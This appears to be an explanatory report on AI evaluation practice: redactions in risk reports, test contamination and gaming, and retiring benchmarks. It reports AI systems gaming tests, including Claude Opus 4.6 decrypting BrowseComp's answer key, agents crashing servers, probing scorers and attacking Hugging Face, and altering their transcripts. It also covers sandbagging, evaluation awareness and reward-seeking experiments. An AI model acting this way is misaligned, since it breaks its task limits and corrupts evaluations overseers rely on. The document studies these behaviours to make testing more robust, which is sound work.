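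Publishing the criticism was unusually open and let readers know that something important was missing. But a company's own model isn't an independent reviewer, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't requested an external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed how much the company had disclosed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", and thought the trust should request a review at least next time.

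Sharing the full report with at least 200 employees is a useful safeguard because they can report concerns anonymously, and the company would struggle to keep that many people quiet about a seriously misleading redaction. But they work for the company, and they can't publish the missing text to prove that a redaction is misleading.

Outside reviewers are more independent, and the limited evidence from them is reassuring. METR (2025) also found the redactions in Anthropic's earlier pilot report justified on balance. But both reviews cover a single company that volunteered for them, so they are weak evidence of how other developers use redactions.

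The company can also control whether the review itself is published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto easier to notice. Anthropic's policy promises more freedom in a full external review, where reviewers would be barred only from publishing confidential information.

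Graded disclosure has a similar weakness if the company chooses who sees the details. In a letter, members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to give them information they had requested about its cybersecurity incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledge in it that Anthropic had agreed to work with METR on an independent review. But it shows that even elected officials may not get the details without a legal right to them.

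None of these safeguards works well against omissions that the company doesn't mark. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed. Anthropic privately told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The sabotage report omitted this, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included it. The section on automated research also had no marked redactions for METR to review, although it relied heavily on evidence Anthropic hadn't published.

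A fixed checklist would make such omissions easier to spot. If a developer either answered each STREAM criterion for each test or marked the answer as withheld, readers could see which parts of the method were missing. They would still depend on the developer to disclose known problems with the test, so an attestation should also cover whether the developer told the reviewer about any problems left out of the public report.

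## How publication can spoil a test and how to prevent it

Publishing a test can make its results unreliable in four ways. The test items can enter a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to the test. A model can also recognise the test and behave differently, or search the web or a computer system for the answers or the scoring rule. Some of these problems arise only if the test items are public, while others can arise from a description of the method alone.

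| What goes wrong | Is a published description enough to cause it? |
|---|---|
| Test items enter training data | No, the items must be out in some form |
| Developers tune a model to the test | Yes, though having the items makes it easier |
| A model recognises the test | It can contribute, but a model can also spot a test from its style |
| A model looks up the answers | No, the answers must be somewhere the model can reach |
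| A model works out how to satisfy the scorer | Yes |

A model report normally comes out after the tests it describes, so publishing a method in the report can't affect those results, but it could spoil tests of later models.

### Test items in training data

A test is contaminated when its items or answers are in a model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes into training data. When developers gather text from the web, they may collect a benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Some developers also include test items deliberately to get a higher score.

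In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of models on data containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with model size and the number of copies. Later fine-tuning raised the scores of lightly contaminated models but lowered those of heavily contaminated ones. Readers therefore cannot correct a contaminated score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

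Reworded copies of test items can also spoil a test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded items raised a fairly small model's scores to the level of GPT-4. Software that searches training data for matching phrases would miss such items.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer may then add unnecessary safeguards, or dismiss a real warning by blaming contamination. In a test of whether a model behaves well, contamination can make the model look safer than it is.

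A description doesn't cause this problem, because it doesn't contain the answers.

### Tuning a model to the test

A developer who knows a test's subject, format and scoring can write thousands of similar practice questions and train a model on them, without seeing the real ones. The model then becomes good at questions of that type but may not have the broader ability. Angulo and colleagues point to models that did well on newly written mathematics problems but often failed when someone changed the names or numbers, or added an irrelevant clause.

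Tuning can also lower a score, which a developer may want on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The developer could train a model to refuse or answer badly on the topics that a well-known biology test covers, without removing its underlying knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* warns that more information about a test's design makes it easier for a developer with bad intentions to game the test.

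A developer that knows the details of a test could tune a model to it, which is a reason for outside evaluators to keep some details of their tests private. It is a poor reason for a developer to hide its own test from the public, because the developer already knows everything about that test and could secretly tune a model to it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability evaluation might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of its behaviour, it might act better than it would with real users.

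In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model to classify them. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out this ability, such as whether the interaction seemed intended for a real purpose or for assessment.

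The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. A result of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family, so models released since are probably at least as good at telling the two kinds apart.

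However, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what models can recognise when prompted, not how often they think about it unprompted or whether they act on it. Which model had written the ordinary transcripts also accounted for about 11% of the variation in the models' answers, so figures from studies with different transcripts aren't easy to compare.

Model reports usually measure how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. This can miss many cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights and found in each an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet when they gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses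 contained no sign that the model knew it was in a test.

Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, with open-weight models, it made little or no difference to their answers. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, so a developer can't rely on a reassuring result from someone else's experiment. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

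Models can recognize a test even if it hasn't been published. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked that an out-of-place sentence in a long document might be there to test its attention. But Li and colleagues included several well-known public benchmarks, so some of the recognition they measured may come from models having read about them.

Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Heidari and colleagues, provide the most direct evidence that descriptions of tests can affect results. They fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. This made the models score as safer on safety benchmarks, even though they never mentioned being in a test. A developer may therefore want to exclude documents about its safety tests, as well as the test items, from training data.

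### Models that look up the answers

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require a model to search the web for facts that are hard to find. In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of how Claude Opus 4.6 had got around it. According to Heidari and colleagues' summary, the model first searched for the answer normally and failed. It then inferred that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded this way on two questions and tried to on 16 others.

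Two questions out of 1,266 barely affect a score, but the case shows that encrypting a published answer key doesn't reliably protect it. This could happen only because the answers were online. A description of BrowseComp might have helped the model identify the benchmark, but it couldn't have supplied the answers.

A model can come across a benchmark's answers in an ordinary search without identifying the benchmark. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi Deep Research, a system that searches the web in many steps, on six medical benchmarks. It came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the 2,089 questions in MedMCQA, a set of old medical entrance exam questions, and to 23 of the 2,450 in the newer MedXpertQA.

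On MedMCQA, about 19% of the system's provisional answers were correct just before it found a leaked answer, and 79% were correct just after. The first figure might have been higher if Wang and colleagues had not counted steps with no provisional answer as wrong.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks of all kinds raised scores by up to 4%. The 4% figure comes from a set of only 149 difficult questions. The system found the explicit answer to three of them, which could add about two percentage points at most. Differences in difficulty between the groups of questions they compared may explain some of the rest.

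Frequent leaks can also have little effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have helped it much.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the model had succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online. In 0.1% of the records for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the model had succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code. These are minimum rates, because the search may have missed cases.

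### Models that look for the scoring rule

Hamin and Edelman found the highest cheating rate, 4.8%, on an internal version of a cybersecurity benchmark. Models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the automated scorer accepted this. This cheating didn't involve looking up answers. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute also reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It warns that a model can seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment.

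A published description can help a model look for such gaps, but it can also mislead the model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI had first said instead that the agents had reached an answer key.

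The agents had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and concluded from it that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. They spent a great deal of effort trying to get around this check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't used it, so a much simpler form of cheating would have worked.

This is good evidence that a description alone can change what models do in a test. It is weaker evidence that secrecy would have prevented the incident, because many agents had accidentally impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to cheat regardless of what the paper contained. METR's finding about motive is also a judgement, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the more than a thousand very long transcripts behind it.

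Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested more directly whether models do what they think a grader wants (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other was taught the reverse. Both then faced a programming task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

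| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader much more closely. Neither version had gone through safety training, so released models may behave differently.

A model might change its behaviour after learning a real test's scoring rule from a model report. This is an inference from Højmark and colleagues' results, since they didn't test published scoring rules. It is plausible because the invented documents they used resembled ordinary training text. But they produced whole collections of documents to instil one belief, and a single model report would probably have a much smaller effect.

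A developer can keep its detailed grading instructions private until it has finished using them, and give a dated copy to an outside party before the test.

### Marker strings

A marker string, also called a canary string, is a unique piece of random text that a test's designers put in every file containing test items. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove those files. Evaluators can also give a model the first part of the string and see if it completes the rest, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests. If it does, the model was almost certainly trained on text containing the string.

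Marker strings are easy to add, so there is little reason not to use them. But they work only if developers filter their training data for them. People who copy a question into a forum post, translate it or reword it will probably leave the string out, so a model that can't complete the string may still have seen the questions. Marker strings also don't stop a model from finding the page during a test.

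### Held-out sets

A held-out set is a group of test items that the designers keep private so they can compare scores on it with scores on the published items. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this arrangement because outside experts can judge the test from the published items, while models can't memorise the private ones.

In an invented example, a model answers 160 of 200 public questions correctly (80%) and 136 of 200 held-out questions (68%). The gap is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is:

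√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 200) ≈ 0.043, or about 4.3 percentage points

The gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 95% range runs from about 3.5 to 20.5 points, so the size of the effect is still quite uncertain. With only 33 questions in each set, the standard error would be about 10.7 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

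Even a clear gap doesn't prove contamination, because the held-out questions may be harder, and the formula doesn't account for differences in difficulty. Designers might publish the questions that are easiest to explain, or write the held-out set later, after learning how to make questions harder.

Wang and colleagues' results show how easily groups of questions can differ. On one benchmark, Tongyi Deep Research scored 93% on questions where its searches turned up no benchmark-related pages and 88% on questions where they did. It probably searched longer on harder questions and so came across more of these pages, since finding them is unlikely to have lowered its score.

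The best solution is to write all 400 questions first and decide at random which to publish. If it is too late for that, evaluators can run both sets on an older model that finished training before the public set came out. Suppose the older model scores 65% on the public set and 54% on the held-out set. That 11-point gap can't come from contamination, so unequal difficulty probably explains most of the newer model's gap too. If the older model scored about the same on both sets, contamination or tuning would be a much better explanation.

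The absence of a gap doesn't prove that a test is clean either. Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types and argue that a held-out set prevents only the first:

- Direct: the model has trained on the test items.
- Derivative: it has trained on the material that the items came from, such as a published case report.
- Temporal: it has trained on later events that reveal the answer, for example when a test asks it to predict something that has already happened.
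- Distributional: it has trained on so many similar items that it can follow the pattern without the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: it gets the answer during the test.

The derivative, temporal and distributional types can raise scores on both sets by the same amount, leaving no gap to detect. However, knowing the source material is a flaw only if the test is meant to measure something else. For example, if experts base a question on a published virology paper that the model has memorised, the model may still be able to pass that knowledge on to a novice. The score then fairly measures what the model knows but is poor evidence of whether it could solve a new problem.

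### Sample items and fresh items

STREAM asks for a single sample item. Publishing one exposes very little of the test, but the developer should leave it out of later scores. Other developers could also use it as a template for practice questions, although a good description of the test would help them nearly as much.

Designers write fresh items after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have trained on them. OpenAI's Bio-Probe similarly uses unpublished experimental results. Fresh items are expensive when experts have to write them, and a new set may be harder or easier than the last one, which makes it difficult to compare models over time. Fresh items can also follow an old pattern that the model has trained on.

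To check for this, Angulo and colleagues suggest changing details in the questions that shouldn't affect their difficulty, such as names and numbers, and reporting the scores on both the original and the changed questions. The evaluators should choose the changes before they see any scores.

For some subjects, designers can publish a procedure that generates new items instead of publishing the items themselves. Anyone can then produce a fresh set and repeat the test. This suits mathematics and some programming tasks, but it would be much harder for questions that depend on a virologist's practical experience.

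### Private tests and control of the test environment

A third party can write a test and keep it secret from both the developer and the public. This is the best protection against tuning, since the developer doesn't know what to tune the model to. But if the evaluator runs the model on the developer's servers, the questions pass through those servers, so the developer needs to agree not to keep them or train on them. Readers also have to trust the evaluator's description of a test they can't see, and the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

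None of these arrangements stops a model from finding answers during the test if it can access them. Evaluators can block web access or limit it to a fixed set of pages, and they can remove solutions left in the test environment. Hamin and Edelman also recommend using AI tools to help check the transcripts for cheating, and stating clearly in the prompt what the model may do.

Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions in the prompt as a protection, because they work only if the model obeys them. Clear instructions are still worth including because they make it easier to judge whether a model cheated, but a developer shouldn't cite them as evidence that it didn't.

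METR found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined from the July incident. Evaluators who test very capable models therefore need a separate record of what the model did, stored where the model can't change it.

These precautions apply to one run of a test, so a benchmark's designers can't guarantee that every score on it will be free of contamination. Whoever publishes a score has to report the precautions taken, and few currently do. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine model reports, benchmark papers and evaluators' reports, and included 38 of these documents in the results. Only 5% fully reported what was done about direct contamination. Of the 21 where the model could have obtained answers during the test, one fully reported the precautions against this. These figures are rough because the coders often disagreed.

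A developer can report most of this in a few lines. For each score, it should state whether the items were public, when the model's training data ended, whether the model had web access, and whether anyone checked the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues also allow "unknown" as an answer, with a reason. An outside evaluator often can't find out what a company trained its model on, and readers who see "unknown" will know that they need to ask the company.

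## How to replace an outdated evaluation method

Even a test that nobody has leaked or gamed eventually stops being useful, usually because models become too good at it. The developer then has to change the test, which affects the scores. Readers can mistake that effect for progress or decline unless the developer reports it separately.

### Signs that a test needs replacing

| Sign | How it shows in the data |
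|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models' scores bunch together near the top, or stop rising while harder tests show clear progress |
| Contamination | A model reproduces the official answer, or solves items that nobody could solve from the question alone |
| Better elicitation | The same model scores higher on the same items with new prompts, new tools or more computing time |
| Errors in items or grading | Strong models keep failing the same items, and experts who inspect those items find faults |
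| A changed view of the threat | Nothing in the scores, but no plausible score would change the decision any more |

The AAIMES Network calls an evaluation saturated when it no longer separates high-scoring models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. The differences could be random noise, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out.

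Saturation is easier to recognise when a harder test is available. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On short challenges in simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, which makes them look almost equal, but Irregular's harder tests showed a sharp increase in ability. Similar scores don't always mean saturation, though. The two models scored 52% and 51% on evading detection, and since both had plenty of room to improve, they are probably about equally good at it.

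When a developer's view of a threat changes, it can easily miss that a test has become outdated, because the test may still work. Anthropic already treats its most capable models as able to help novices make known weapons, so a higher score on a test of that ability wouldn't change their rating. Its September 2026 model report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 therefore includes a separate group of tests, including one on designing RNA sequences, for the higher threshold of replacing rare experts.

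An evaluation method can show several signs of being outdated at once, which makes a new score hard to interpret. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have known some of the older vulnerabilities from its training, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. Running an older model on both versions would help distinguish between these explanations.

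### How quickly a hard test can wear out

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

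*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its runs that finished. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The jump was sudden partly because the test had a single goal, recovering the password hash of an administrator account, so a model that got most of the way there still failed. Evaluators can get earlier warning by also recording which intermediate steps a model completes. Time and cost remain informative even after every run succeeds. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

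The institute also disclosed a mistake in its set-up. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes the technical report as saying that an error in the router's configuration let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows security features, and no human or AI team was responding to the attack.

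These details make the result less alarming for real companies, but they don't explain why two models always succeeded and a third never did, assuming all three had the same advantage. If the institute repairs the router, it should give the repaired network a new version number and retest the same models on it. Otherwise, readers won't know whether a later failure is due to a weaker model or a harder test.

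Irregular had concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the same model solved the institute's hardened network. The evaluators used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", but the difference matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity uses that word. The institute believes its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

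It is also hard to predict how long a new test will last. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute cut its estimate of how long it takes for the length of cybersecurity tasks models can handle to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models have since outpaced the February estimate. At the February rate, if a test takes five months to build, models will be able to handle tasks about twice as long by the time it is finished. Evaluators should therefore start building a replacement while the current test still works.

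### How to change a method without losing the comparison

A developer or evaluator that changes a test should:

1. announce what it changed and why
2. run some old models and the newest ones on both versions
3. report the effect of the change separately from the models' progress
4. keep the old results available, with a label that explains their status
5. number the versions.

Suppose an old model scores 70% on the original test and 50% on a harder replacement, and a new model scores 60% on the replacement. The new model is better by ten percentage points on the replacement, but someone who compares its 60% with the old model's 70% on the original test will conclude that models have got worse.

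The AAIMES Network suggests giving each version of a test a three-part number, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes when evaluators significantly redesign the test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. The network also recommends keeping full logs, including the model version, the settings and the exact code version. Evaluators can sometimes use these logs to correct an old score without rerunning the whole test.

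Small corrections are worth publishing too, along with what caused them. In the change log of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one of the model's scores on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check had found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight of them.

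### METR's revision of its time-horizon measure

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. It is the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

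METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) changed the set of tasks and the software used to run them. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228, and updated another 53. It removed or modified tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, models could easily cheat on them, or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, which the UK institute developed.

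| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were very wide. But the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. Although none of the models had changed, the estimated doubling time for those released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the estimated growth in time horizons from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold a year.

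METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It could rule out the new software as the main cause because it had tested several models with both programs. The results for o3 show how this works:

| o3's time horizon | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

o3's time horizon was longer on the new tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by three minutes on the new ones. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o both did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them slightly more. If METR had published only the figures for the old tasks on Vivaria and the new tasks on Inspect, outsiders could not have separated the effect of changing the tasks from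 the effect of changing the program.

METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures something slightly different from version 1.0. Some readers paid more attention to the new trend; the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, for example, called the faster estimate of progress the most relevant news from the update. The faster estimate may well be more accurate, but part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

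The comparison also has gaps. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed major changes to the software. The two trends since 2023 therefore use slightly different sets of models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this only weakly confirms the earlier result because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the three earliest models. Evaluators can avoid some of these gaps by testing models before they become unavailable. METR ran two models on the new tasks with the old software before their developer withdrew them.

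METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still shows the results of both versions, with data to download and a dated log of updates. One entry, from March 2026, records the correction of a statistical mistake. METR explains that its curve-fitting had included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, and that removing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR didn't change the version number, so two people citing "Time Horizon 1.1" for the same model could give different figures. Adding a third digit, as in 1.1.1, would have prevented this.

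The penalty mattered most for the strongest models because they fail so few tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, better results can even lower its estimated time horizon. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 by changing its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

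Version 1.1 was soon out of date as well. In its progress report for February 2026, METR called the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated". In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The notice is a good model for other evaluators, because readers learn where the test stops working and can keep using the lower part of the scale.

### Retiring a benchmark

Sometimes it is better to abandon a benchmark than to repair it. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, each checked by experts. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that this was part of the company's work under its Preparedness Framework, because the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of one of the framework's risk levels. The benchmark became a standard measure in announcements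 of new models.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated whether the models or the questions were responsible for the slowdown.

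OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions because they required a detail that was not in the question, such as a particular function name.

Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved every other problem would score about 84%. The best score of 80.9% may therefore have been close to the highest that a model could fairly achieve. The 84% figure is only a rough limit, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems in this study and a model can sometimes pass a faulty problem by guessing or remembering the expected detail.

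Some models had apparently memorized relevant material from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a setting from the software's release notes that the hidden checks required but the question didn't specify. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the original problems or their solutions. A model could therefore score higher because it had seen more of the benchmark in training rather than because it was better at programming.

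A company could use an argument like this to drop a benchmark on which its competitors are ahead. OpenAI's case is fairly convincing because the company published the audit's figures and named individual problems that others can inspect. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a temporary replacement and acknowledged finding some contamination there too. Continuing the old trend requires models with scores on both benchmarks, since 60% on one may represent more skill than 80% on the other.

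A benchmark's results can stay public after it is retired. Epoch AI, a research organisation, still shows scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but labels the benchmark "Flawed". It also notes that it significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so readers know that later improvements may not all come from the models.

By September 2026, Anthropic's list of coding tests had a heading for SWE-bench Pro but not for SWE-bench Verified. Many of its other benchmarks had version numbers, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OSWorld 2.0. If a retired benchmark contributed to a safety decision, the developer should state which evidence replaces it.

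### When no test can rule out a capability

A developer may have to make a decision about a model before a harder test is ready. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests for automated research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't take over the work of AI researchers.

METR reviewed the survey and found several problems. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

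Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had lowered their estimates on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the original question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these conversations. Since Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk, any corrections were likely to make the model look safer.

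METR also doubted that employees could judge the limits of a model they had used only briefly. It recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main reasons were its own tests and the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. A developer doesn't have evidence from public use when deciding whether to release a new model.

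Anthropic used a wider range of evidence in its September 2026 report, including Mythos 5.1's shortcomings compared with human researchers, an internal benchmark, measures of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the trend in an index of overall capability, and METR's testing. Anthropic concluded that the model was well below its human researchers and was speeding up research in line with current trends.

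Using different kinds of evidence is better than relying on one small survey, because they are unlikely to share the same flaw. But a model that is in line with the trend may still be close to the threshold, so the developer needs to state where on the trend the threshold lies.

The same report shows how a saturated test can leave a question unanswered. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That judgment is reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed the score. But a developer should decide before running such a test whether a high score would still count as evidence.

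Critics have objected to the reliance on judgement. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting for" the company's researchers and engineers. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the report in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the tests of the model's autonomy were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

A developer can instead treat a threshold as crossed when it can't show that the model falls below it, as OpenAI did when it applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent. This is easier to justify in public, since the developer doesn't have to prove that an ability is absent. But the developer may end up adding safeguards or delaying a release unnecessarily.

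Judgements are harder than benchmark scores to publish in a form others can check, because nobody outside the company can repeat a survey of its staff. Employees may base their answers on confidential projects, and they have a stake in the company's success. With only 16 respondents, publishing individual answers could also reveal who gave them.

| Evidence | Why outsiders struggle to check it | What the developer can still publish |
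|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | They can't repeat it or question the respondents | The exact questions and possible answers, how many people the company asked, how long they had used the model, and the totals before and after any follow-up |
| Expert judgement | It may depend on confidential or hazardous examples | The experts' qualifications, what they saw, which of the model's failures they considered decisive, and any disagreement |
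| Trends in several indicators | The company holds the data and chooses which indicators to show | A list of indicators fixed in advance, their past values, and the change in each that would count as a warning |

Companies may not want competitors to know how fast their research is going. They can still publish the trend by setting the first measurement to 100 and reporting later ones relative to it. If a company's measure of research speed went from 100 to 105 to 130 over three reports, readers would see the acceleration without learning the underlying figures.

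## How to change the framework's commitments

Readers have more reason to be suspicious when a developer changes a commitment in its framework than when it changes a test, because the new commitment changes what the developer has to do about the scores rather than the scores themselves. Companies need to revise their frameworks as they learn more, and the rules on revision mostly concern how openly they do it.

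### What the law and the companies require

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material" modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change counts. Rewriting a capability threshold would surely count, but a change to how often the developer tests its models is harder to classify.

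The 30 days also mean that a company could relax a rule, release a model the next day that the old rule would have held back, and explain the change a month later. The duty covers only the framework that a company uses to comply with the law. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate documents for that, so rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework probably doesn't trigger it.

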